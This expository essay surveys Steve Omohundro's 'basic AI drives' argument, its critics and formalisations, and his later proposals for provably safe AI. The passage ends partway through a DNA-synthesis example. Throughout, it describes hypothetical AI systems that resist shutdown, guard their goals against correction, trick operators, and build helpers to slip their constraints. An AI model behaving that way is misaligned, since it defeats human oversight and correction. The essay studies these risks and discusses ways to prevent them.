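# Steve Omohundro's path from "The Basic AI Drives" to provably safe AI

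## The 2008 argument that goal-seeking AI systems develop drives

Steve Omohundro is an American computer scientist who writes about how advanced artificial intelligence is likely to behave and how engineers might make it safe. He began to present his best-known ideas in 2007, when he ran a company called Self-Aware Systems and sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which studied the social consequences of AI. His company was working on self-improving AI. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) defined this as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve.

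In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro drew on economics to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources, even if their designers chose a harmless goal and never thought of such behaviour. He called these tendencies drives, and held that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2023 paper, he and the physicist Max Tegmark drew on mathematical logic to argue that only systems with machine-checked proofs of safety can keep such AI under control.

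A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much the system values it. Since the result of an action is usually uncertain, a system that compares actions needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the system thinks it is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability the system gives to o if it takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o. For a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins, entering a tournament with a 30% chance of ten wins and a 70% chance of none has an expected utility of 3.

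A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. A sorting program's specification might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Such a proof covers every input, whereas a test covers only some. A proof checker is a small program that checks whether each step of a formal proof is valid, so a user has to trust the checker but not whoever wrote the proof. In an October 2007 lecture at Stanford, Omohundro recalled some thirty lines of code that fifteen researchers and graduate students had examined over about six months before anyone noticed a fault. He concluded that people should not write software at all, and described systems that would take a formal specification and produce provably correct code. At this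 point he saw proof as a way to prevent bugs, and when he discussed the dangers of an AI's goals in the same lecture, he reasoned from economics.

### From a goal to a set of drives

The argument has four premises:

1. A capable system chooses the actions that it predicts will best serve its goal.
2. Improving itself is one such action, and an unusually valuable one, since it makes every later action more effective.
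3. A system with incoherent preferences can lose resources for nothing, so a system that improves itself will move towards maximizing expected utility.
4. For almost any utility function, expected utility is higher if the system keeps that function unchanged, goes on running, gains resources and uses them efficiently.

It follows that a capable system will do all these things unless its goals or its surroundings make them too costly.

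Premise 1 is close to a definition. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) described an intelligent system as anything that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. It doesn't matter whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The system must list its options, predict their consequences well into the future, choose the best option and then correct its model of the world. Its preferences and beliefs are separate components, so it can learn much more about the world without changing what it values.

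Such a system can change its own software and hardware. A faster algorithm would help with everything the system does afterwards, so Omohundro expected a strong pressure towards self-improvement. But a change that subtly altered the system's goal would spoil its entire future, as judged by its present goal. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before making changes, and to write their goals down explicitly, because a goal that exists only as a by-product of a complicated algorithm might not survive the next revision.

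The argument for coherent preferences comes from economics. In Omohundro's example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in New York, it drives to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, using up time and fuel to end where it began, and it could repeat the trip indefinitely. An agent with a utility function would never do this, because the function would need U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis), which no three numbers satisfy. Similarly, if an agent's beliefs about probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets, each of which it willingly accepts, that together lose it money whatever happens.

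John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundations of the expected utility theorem in the 1940s, and later economists extended it to cases, such as horse races, in which nobody knows the objective odds. In Omohundro's version, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function and set of beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. The economists had started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. Omohundro granted that an AI that evolved in some complicated way might not obey any particular list of axioms, so he based his argument on wasted resources instead. A system that departs from expected utility maximization wastes space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work), and a system that examines itself has a reason to stop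 the waste.

Omohundro argued that self-improving machines should get closer to this ideal than people have, because they can look for their own flaws before anyone exploits them. Evolution corrects only the flaws that current conditions select against. He gave the example of a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered such a bumper, so evolution had not corrected the mistake.

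The theorem describes only agents with no vulnerabilities. Omohundro predicted that real systems would come close to that condition, but this does not follow from the theorem, and he qualified the prediction. He expected a system to fix an irrationality only when the fix did not take too many resources, and he called reasoning within computational limits the central practical question. The theorem also requires that an agent be able to rank any two outcomes. Omohundro thought this reasonable because a system might have to choose between any two.

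Once a system ranks outcomes by a utility function, it ranks changes to that function by the same standard. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who rewires it to love burning them. The later agent would be content, but it is the present one that decides whether to guard against the arsonist, and by its lights the result is a disaster. Self-protection takes even less reasoning. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, put it as a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then the system should try to stay on. Neither emotion nor an evolutionary past comes into it, and he applied the same logic to companies, committees and bacteria. (By then others had begun to build formal models of the drives, which he welcomed.)

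AI systems need resources because all computation and physical action use them up. The danger comes from what the utility function leaves out. If it counts only chess games, harming other people doesn't lower the system's utility, and Omohundro expected theft, fraud and bank robbery to look like good ways of getting resources unless the designers build in respect for property. He regarded efficiency as far more benign and described it mathematically. Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of memory S, with s going to one and S − s to the other, and the aim is to minimize their total running time, T₁(s) + T₂(S − s). At the best division, T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s), meaning a little more memory would speed up either program by the same amount. Otherwise, moving some memory from one program to the other would reduce the total running time. He thought the same balance governs how large a body's heart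 should be relative to its lungs.

The list of drives changed between his first paper on the subject, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), and the paper of 2008.

| Tendency | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | starting point of the argument | a drive |
| Acting as a rational economic agent | result of self-improvement | a drive |
| Guarding the utility function | part of self-preservation | a drive |
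| Guarding the measurement of utility | not one of the four drives | a drive |
| Self-preservation | a drive | a drive |
| Acquiring resources | a drive | a drive |
| Using resources efficiently | a drive | a drive, paired with acquisition |
| Creativity | a drive | not on the list |

The four drives of 2007 are grouped by what a system can do with resources: use them better, avoid losing them, get more of them, or find new ways of turning them into utility. The 2008 list instead follows the steps of the argument, and it leaves out the last of these drives, creativity. The later list is a good deal darker as a result, because creativity was the drive Omohundro thought pushed AI in a human direction, since it might give rise to music, love or poetry.

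### The chess robot in numbers

Omohundro's usual example is a robot built to play chess that ends up resisting being switched off. He gave no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it will win from now on. If it lets its operators switch it off, it wins none. If it resists, the effort reduces its wins by 10, but it has a 50% chance of staying on and winning 1,000.

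EU(comply) = 0

EU(resist) = 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490

So the robot resists being switched off, although its program contains nothing about survival. The designers could then add a term to the utility function that subtracts 600 whenever it resists.

EU(resist) = 490 − 600 = −110

The robot complies. It is still under pressure not to, since a thousand wins are worth as much to it as before, but something now outweighs that pressure. The drive has been "explicitly counteracted" in this sense. Omohundro described the drives in the same terms in 2007, saying that an agent will follow them unless there is an explicit payoff for not doing so, and that not following them has an economic cost.

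The sums also limit Omohundro's claim that a system would do almost anything to avoid being shut down. With a chance of success below 1%, this robot would not resist, because the effort would lose it more wins than it could expect to save. A penalty that works today may also fail later if the robot becomes more capable. If it could succeed nine times in ten, resisting would be worth 900 − 10 − 600 = 290, and the penalty of 600 would no longer deter it. A designer who fixes the penalty in advance is therefore guessing how capable the system will become. If the penalty covers only what the robot itself does, the robot incurs no penalty when a helper program resists on its behalf. Omohundro similarly warned in the 2008 paper that a system with a built-in time limit might create helpers that have none.

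### When a system would change its own goals

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that a system will preserve its utility function. All three arise because the function is physically stored in the world that the system is trying to influence.

Omohundro imagined a system whose utility function refers to itself by measuring the total time during which the stored function has the value zero. The best the system can do is overwrite the function with zero, after which it has no motivation to do anything, including change back. He thought designers were unlikely to want such a system. He also thought it improbable that a utility function would take up so much storage that a system would gain by deleting the parts it expects never to use.

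The remaining case came from Carl Shulman, and Omohundro found it more interesting. An agent facing a possible attacker may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting the attacker see the change. Suppose the attacker would gain 50 units of utility from an attack, and retaliation would reduce the attacker's utility by 80 and the victim's by 20. A victim with ordinary preferences will not retaliate, because doing so only adds to its losses, and the attacker knows this. Once the victim has altered itself so that it would retaliate, the attacker expects to end up 30 worse off and stays away. Omohundro grouped this with the other "odd cases", which seems too quick. Threats and promises between agents are less unusual than self-referring utility functions, and wherever they matter a system may have a reason to edit its own goals.

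Wireheading looks like a fourth exception. The word comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button for stimulation and refused food and sex. Similarly, a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins might raise the count directly instead of playing. Omohundro argued that this depends on how the designers formulate the utility function. If the goal is to make the register as large as possible, the robot can do that without playing chess. If the goal is to win games in the world, the robot can predict that tampering with the register won't win it more games, and so reject the idea. On this view, a well-built system will try to protect its measurements from corruption, including by itself.

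"The Basic AI Drives" gives a real example of a system corrupting its own measure of success. Eurisko, a learning program from 1976, rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Omohundro's solution is sound within its limits, but it leaves the designer with the difficulty of stating the goal in terms of what happens in the world rather than any signal that stands in for it.

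### Barriers, utility functions and a constitution

Omohundro did not believe that engineers could stop a system from modifying itself by keeping its machine code out of its reach or by giving it an aversion to changing itself. If a self-modification serves the system's goal, the system will treat any barrier to it as one of the "problems to solve". It may attack the operating system's protections or, as he added in the paper, persuade or trick its operators into making the change for it. An aversion doesn't remove the benefit of the improvement, so the system may seek that benefit indirectly. It could build a proxy to run the improved computation, or write a new layer of software on top of its own code and improve only that layer. He called the attempt to stop self-improvement "a hopeless task" and thought it better to accept self-improvement and steer it.

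The argument shows how a clever system might get around several particular barriers, but leaves open whether there is a barrier that cleverness cannot get around. Omohundro later came to rely on one such barrier, mathematical proof, which according to Self-Aware Systems constrains "even superintelligences".

In 2007 and 2008 Omohundro put his hopes instead in the system's utility function. A self-improving system can rewrite everything about itself, but it has a reason to leave that function alone. At a Foresight conference in November 2007 he therefore called it "really the only lever" over what such a system does in the long run. The drive that makes a bad goal so hard to correct would also keep a good one in place. It also made specifying the goals urgent, because if designers leave them implicit, the system will eventually write down its own version. He wanted goals that include compassion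 and respect for human rights and property rights, and in the 2008 paper he called for a science of "utility engineering" to work out how to write them, though he had no such science to offer. One idea was to limit resource use, but he conceded that a system with limits would still be under pressure to get more.

His other remedy was law. He told the same conference that even psychopaths behave in a society that reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain. A court fine of 600 has the same effect on the chess robot as a penalty of 600 in its utility function, provided the robot is sure to pay it. If it expects to escape half the time, the expected fine is only 300 and resisting is worth 190 again. Unlike a barrier, law changes the system's own calculation, but a system that looks for ways round barriers can look for ways round the police too. Omohundro recognized this and said that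 ordinary humans would not be powerful enough to enforce the rules, so other AIs would have to do it, under a kind of constitution that it is in everybody's interest to obey. His model was the American constitution, which divides power so that nobody gains too much of it. He favoured special rights for humans and an upper limit on the size of any single entity. He left it to his audience to decide where to set that limit and who counts as human once people begin to merge with machines.

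## Whether the drives argument holds

In slides from 2011, Omohundro restated the drives as four theorems. A rational system won't change its utility function, will resist anyone else's attempt to change it, will resist shutdown, and will seek more resources. He gave no proofs but listed four assumptions: the mind is external to its environment, utility is a function of the environment, self-modification carries a utility penalty, and actions are effective but also carry a utility penalty.

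The first theorem is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a system with utility function U considers replacing it with V. If it switches, it will follow the plan that scores best on V, which cannot score higher on U than the plan it would have followed by keeping U. The switch therefore gains nothing, and because self-modification itself lowers its score on U, the system ends up worse off. The exceptions from 2008 disappear because here the mind and its utility function are outside the world. But that assumption is hard to reconcile with the theorem about shutdown, since it is unclear how anyone could switch off a mind that is not in their environment.

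Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted the drives into four kinds: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Self-protection now included guarding the utility function and making copies in different places. He thought even a system with many copies would usually want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of its copies' commitment. He also added a drive to explore, eventually into space, because resources are worth more the sooner a system gets them.

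Omohundro's tone also hardened. He wrote that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, the robot will become a killer. That "will" is too strong, because the robot would have reason to kill, or to resist in any other way, only if doing so were likely enough to succeed.

Omohundro later wrote two essays answering the website Edge's annual question. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) disputed the idea that intelligent systems will automatically be ethical. He argued that a system's goals are separate from its reasoning, so someone could give a beneficial system harmful goals. He also expected military and economic arms races to hurry such systems into use. A year later, *Deep Learning, Semantics, And Society* distinguished networks that only classify their inputs from those that learn by reinforcement to take actions that earn rewards. His strongest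 warning was about a coming generation of systems that would model the world and reason in detail about what to do. He didn't mention the drives there, but the 2008 argument applies most clearly to these systems.

### How others took up the idea

Carl Shulman, who had suggested the revenge case to Omohundro, asked how dangerous the drives are when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that a lower chance of success also reduces the motive for conflict. If S is the AI's utility from successful aggression, F its utility from failure, C its utility from cooperation and p its chance of success, then aggression pays only if

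p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

With illustrative values of 1,000 for S, 0 for F and 300 for C, the AI needs a better than 30% chance of winning for aggression to be worthwhile. If humans can satisfy most of what it wants with few resources, so that C rises to 900, it needs better than 90%. The AI still has the drives in this analysis, but they don't determine what it does on their own. Shulman therefore suggested building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI gains from cooperation and from successful aggression.

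The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its now-common name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. His thesis was that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

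Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps with many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. He also thought that software which can easily copy itself might put less weight on preserving any one copy than on preserving its goal. An agent without the technology to exploit new resources easily may not find them worth acquiring, and rivals may already hold them if it arrives late. But where acquiring resources takes no effort, even a modest goal can lead to unlimited demand. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has made 32.

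In December 2024 Omohundro shared the Future of Life Award with Batya Friedman and the late James Moor, two pioneers of ethics in computing. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) called his work foundational to understanding AI safety. The award is good evidence of his influence, but it is not an independent assessment of the argument, because the institute's president, Max Tegmark, was Omohundro's co-author in 2023.

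### Two attempts at proof

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to state the argument mathematically. Both had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Omohundro had advised under an earlier name. Their model universe consists of separate regions, and at each step an agent chooses an action in every region. A resource is anything that makes further actions available, including technology as well as energy and matter. Actions may consume or produce resources. The agent adds up its utility for the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total.

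Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. Let u be the most utility it can get elsewhere without outside resources. Suppose also that it can extract resources from the region by a plan that produces at least as many resources as it uses, and that these would support a strategy elsewhere with utility greater than u. By the theorem, every optimal strategy then includes some resource-producing action in that region. If what happens in the region does affect the agent's utility, but by no more than Δu, the same conclusion follows whenever the better strategy yields more than u + Δu. For example, if u is 100 and the resources would allow 130, the agent will still exploit the region when Δu is 20. When Δu is 50, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

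A toy example shows why an agent may not preserve a region even if it cares about what happens there. Each region is a string of ones and zeros, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a digit. If there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it destroys all the digits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it destroys or flips nearly every zero. Anyone living in either region who liked its original pattern would be disappointed.

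Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. The theorems are useful because they show what a critic has to deny. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Under this model, Tipler would have to show that taking Earth's resources as well would use more resources than it gained, not just that space holds more energy than Earth.

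The second attempt concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked with Markov decision processes. These are models in which an agent moves between states, its action and current state fix the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function R gives each state a number. A policy says which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The paper defines the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

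POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state that it can never leave has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

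The averages depend on which reward functions go into them, so Turner and colleagues needed a less arbitrary sense in which agents "tend" to seek power. They took a reward function and considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Under certain symmetries, which arise in many environments where something can shut the agent down, at least half of the shuffled versions make it optimal to keep more options open. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle in any of three other permanent states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 18.

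*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in one of the original examples. It also extended the approach beyond optimal agents to procedures, including some kinds of training, that would reliably produce different behaviour if given a different target.

These are real theorems, but "power" here means having options. An agent that only keeps itself running can count as seeking power, so the theorems don't show that agents would seek control over people. They also give every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose and change them when a system misbehaves. The theory covers optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to the policies that real systems learn for future work.

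### Do real systems maximize expected utility?

No real system finds the best strategy in every situation. According to Omohundro's 2011 slides, this is because the computation needed for exact rationality grows exponentially with how far ahead the system plans. Bostrom questioned even Omohundro's weaker claim from 2008, that self-improving systems would move towards this ideal. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort.

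Omohundro replied that real systems are irrational, "but not arbitrarily irrational", because something has shaped each of them for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape corporations to make profits, and researchers shape AI systems. He modelled this as a rational designer who has limited computing resources and picks the system with the highest expected utility. If resources are scarce, the best choice may be a system that always does the same thing or reacts by reflex. As resources grow, the designer benefits from adding learning, then deliberation, and eventually self-improvement.

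This seems the right answer to the complaint that the theory describes only ideal agents, but it changes what the theory predicts. A reflex system can't work out that being switched off means playing no chess. It will resist only if its training happened to favour resistance, as evolution favoured animals that flee from predators. So for simpler systems one has to look at the training, and the general argument applies only once a system can plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly conceded that their model can't be used to predict when a limited system would begin to strip a region of its resources, though they were confident that a powerful approximate maximizer would do so if it could work out how.

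### Would other agents change the calculation?

Mark Waser accepted that different goals lead to similar behaviour but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", because cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal. If so, the drive to gather resources would make a system a good trading partner.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that their agent trades only as long as it gains more from trade than from force. They granted that Waser's intuition is reasonable while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Omohundro's 2015 Edge essay supports them on a related point, since a system that behaves well because it benefits from doing so has not thereby acquired good goals. I don't see how Waser can defend his general claim against this reply, but Shulman's inequality suggests that he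 was right about a world where agents are roughly equal in power. The premises of the drives argument don't establish how long such a world would last, because that depends on the balance of power.

The presence of other agents also gives reason to doubt that a system will keep its utility function. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) start from the exception for credible threats that Omohundro allowed in 2008. They consider why a system with utility function U would switch to V, even if acting as V recommends would serve U better, when it could act that way and keep U. They answer that sometimes the change itself brings the benefit. For example, a gunman with a device that reads utility functions may demand a new one, and the system can't satisfy him by merely acting as though its function had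 changed.

Other agents can give a system reason to change its goals only if their behaviour matters to it and they can observe at least part of its utility function. A system far more powerful than everything around it has no such reason. One that faces a few strong rivals will probably make some changes, and one in ruthless competition with its equals might give up almost all of its original goal. Omohundro had moved some way towards this view by 2013, when he allowed that a poor system might sell changes to its goals and that a defeated one might accept changes to avoid destruction. In *Costly Signalling*, Omohundro (2017) added that well-designed AI systems could reliably reveal what they are thinking, which would make such bargains easier.

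Miller and colleagues insisted that none of this weakens the case for worrying about AI. But it does weaken the remedy Omohundro favoured in 2008, which relied on a system keeping whatever goal its designers gave it, because a system that can bargain away the goal of making paperclips can also bargain away compassion.

### From useful goals to catastrophic ones

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the premise that the drives follow from almost any utility function. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes the objection, randomly selected desires make certain choices somewhat more likely without guaranteeing them, and the strength of the bias depends on how one selects the desires. Gallow still finds biases towards preserving desires and keeping options open. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and so claims to establish the direction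 of the effect without averaging over goals. But it leaves open the size of the effect, which was a large part of what Gallow disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but warns that the claim may have limited predictive value.

David Thorstad, who had argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges, objects to a different step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three easily confused claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away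 with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

Omohundro could accept the example, since fairness is the sort of value that counteracts a drive. The two disagree about how often such values will be present. Omohundro treated an adequate set of competing values as difficult to build, while Thorstad thinks the claim that capable systems would lack one needs an argument.

The usual argument is that training can instil the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. This looks like a drive for resources but isn't one, since a rational agent that wanted to open chests would stop collecting keys when they no longer helped. Thorstad replies that such examples come from simple systems, and that language models understand human instructions much better. When he told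 GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. The refusal is some evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act, because a system can know what people value without sharing those values and, as Thorstad notes, one with harmful goals would have reason to hide them.

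### Tests on language models

On StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, recorded after the award, Omohundro said that AI systems able to reason their way to the drives were probably only a year or two away. Researchers have begun to test language models for such reasoning directly. The benchmark InstrumentalEval has six groups of tasks based on the classic convergent goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies it to successive saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 in a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers a program can check. Comparing these versions can help show whether the tendency toward such goals grows during training.

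A second model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and the "instrumental rate" is the share of responses that pass a threshold of 0.5. Two models that behave almost identically could therefore have rates of 0% and 100%, if one's responses all scored 0.45 and the other's all scored 0.55. The benchmark also examines what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real control over its own shutdown.

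*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions before it implies a catastrophic difficulty in shutting systems down, and that the empirical case needs substantially more evidence. Experiments are hard to interpret partly because a model might resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to the drives, such as imitating stories about AI or misreading which instruction takes priority. But experiments could check a narrower prediction of Omohundro's argument, that resistance should appear when staying on would help the system achieve its goal, and fade when the goal is already complete or when resisting would do more to hinder the goal than to advance it.

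## How Omohundro proposed to make AI provably safe, from 2011 to 2023

### Limited systems and scaffolding

The slides from 2011 that state the drives as theorems also turn to the problem of control. Omohundro listed outside forces such as policing, the choice of utility function, and a method he had not applied to AI's goals in 2008, which was to prove that a program has certain safety properties. He wanted proofs of five:

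- The program runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It shuts down reliably in specified conditions.
- It limits its self-improvement to specified types.
- No computation that it starts violates these properties.

The last property rules out the helpers without time limits that he warned about in 2008. None of these properties requires a definition of human values, so they are much easier to specify than the compassionate utility function he had hoped for earlier.

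Proofs also differ from the chess robot's penalty, which could fail once the robot became capable enough. If a program is proven to always shut down in certain conditions, it cannot resist shutdown in those conditions, however capable it becomes. But the proof applies to a model of the hardware, the machine language and the operating system. Omohundro warned that proofs are "only as good as the accuracy of the model", and that engineers had not designed existing hardware to be modelled accurately.

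He also thought that people would need AI to help them design safe AI, so he proposed working in stages. People would first build a limited system, S₁, with proven safety properties on ordinary hardware. They would use S₁ to design better hardware and a less constrained successor, S₂, with stronger guarantees, then use S₂ to design S₃, and so on.

Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compared this to building a stone arch. A half-built arch is unstable, so builders lay the stones over a wooden form and remove the form once the arch can stand. The wooden form represents the early AI systems, which would model human values and construct the safety proofs for their successors. The comparison makes the plan sound a little better than it was, because a builder knows what the finished arch should look like, but nobody could yet say what safety properties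 the later systems should have.

The strategy also has to deal with people who don't follow it. In another post from 2013 on the Self-Aware Systems blog, Omohundro pointed out that a small change to a utility function could turn a powerful system into a harmful one. Without safety limits, such a system could use its resources more efficiently, so its opponents would need more resources to match it. He compared harmful systems to forest fires, which are much easier to put out early. The need for early detection suggested pervasive surveillance, but he hoped AI could confine this to precisely specified dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private.

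In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) gave two cautions about the plan. Engineers can constrain a purely digital computation exactly, but a cosmic ray might flip a bit in a physical system's memory, so the most they can prove about a physical system is that a bad outcome is very unlikely. Redundancy lowers the risk, as in the Univac I, an early computer that ran every calculation on two arithmetic units in parallel and compared the results. If each unit independently made an error once in a million operations, both would make an error on the same operation only once in a trillion. But an adversary would try to destroy that independence, for example by overheating both units at once.

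At this stage, Omohundro also cautioned that proof should add to a good utility function, not replace it. A theorem about a program holds whatever the program's utility function, but a system that wants to break its constraints will look for situations in which the model behind the theorem is wrong. He cited research in which one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another, supposedly separate one by studying traces in their shared cache. He therefore thought that systems should also "want" to obey. A proof is still needed, because a system that wants to obey may interpret a constraint differently from its designers or fail to find actions that satisfy it.

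By March 2014 he was applying proof to individual actions as well as whole programs. In a scheme he called "Accountable AI", an advanced system must prove that an action is justified before taking it. That October, in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, slides for a Stanford class, Omohundro (2014) argued that even superintelligences are limited by mathematics, physics and cryptography. The slides mention "doers and checkers" and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically.

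In September 2014 Omohundro noted that the visible universe can have performed at most 10¹²², or roughly 2⁴⁰⁶, operations since the Big Bang, which is too few to try all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-bit cryptographic keys. He thought this would hold even if the whole universe were a quantum computer. But Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about 2²⁵⁰ steps to find such a key, which is within his limit. A 1,000-bit key would restore his conclusion, at least against this kind of search.

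In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) argued more strongly for proof than he had before. He wrote that an AI that learned morality by reinforcement learning might be safe, but he couldn't see how anyone would become sure enough of this to deploy it responsibly. He argued that people first need a very convincing argument for safety, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. He thought providing a proof would be difficult, but called it "just the only path that appears to be open to us". He still meant to start with tightly limited systems and leave for later the safety properties of systems that act freely in the world. The topics of an interview with Omohundro (2020) include both scaffolding and the drives.

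### Code, hardware and contracts

In May 2023 Omohundro spoke at an MIT conference on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained neural network's internals to work out which algorithms it has learned. Omohundro (2023), *Provably Safe AGI*, summarizes the talk and describes existing alignment methods as very important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. Four months later, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, set out a design meant to work even if the AI tries to defeat it. They traced the design to a 2018 talk by Tegmark, Omohundro's MIT talk, and a paper on scaffolding, Omohundro (2013), *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*.

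Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. A computer checks the proof before running the program. The computer scientist George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for fairly modest properties, such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro thought machine learning could extend it to much harder properties by finding proofs too complex for people.

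Provably compliant hardware is a physical device with a proof that it meets a specification, such as a lock that opens only with the correct key or a plane that won't fly into buildings. The most important example for AI is a GPU that runs only proof-carrying code. GPUs are the chips that run most large models, and a program on a compliant GPU would be unable to break the chip's rules.

A provable contract is secure hardware that allows a physical action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. Omohundro explains the idea most clearly in a later essay, *Regulating AGI*. A provable contract only states a constraint, unlike a smart contract, which has to spell out what to do in every situation. The participants propose any action they like and attach a proof that it complies, and the contract carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid. The AI-enforced law he had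 favoured in 2007 relied on punishment, but a provable contract doesn't need it because the hardware doesn't carry out forbidden actions.

People will sometimes need to change the rules, and a provable meta-contract controls how they do it. It might set a voting procedure for amending a contract, or require every contract to comply with local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that the highest meta-contract could encode basic human values that all other contracts must satisfy.

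### A request to a DNA synthesis machine

Tegmark and Omohundro considered a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. They wanted checks on the design software, the chips that run it, the machine that synthesizes the DNA, and the drones. The example below uses the synthesis machine to show how the parts fit together, and its rule and figures are only illustrative.

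Suppose the machine's contract allows it to make a sequence only if no stretch of 50 letters appears on an official list of dangerous sequences. For a sequence s of 900 letters and a list D, the rule is:

s[i … i + 49] ∉ D, for every i from 1 to 851

The request then goes through four steps:

1. An AI designs the sequence and writes a proof that it complies with the rule. The laboratory submits both.
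2. The machine's secure hardware checks a digital signature to confirm that its copy of the list is genuine and current.
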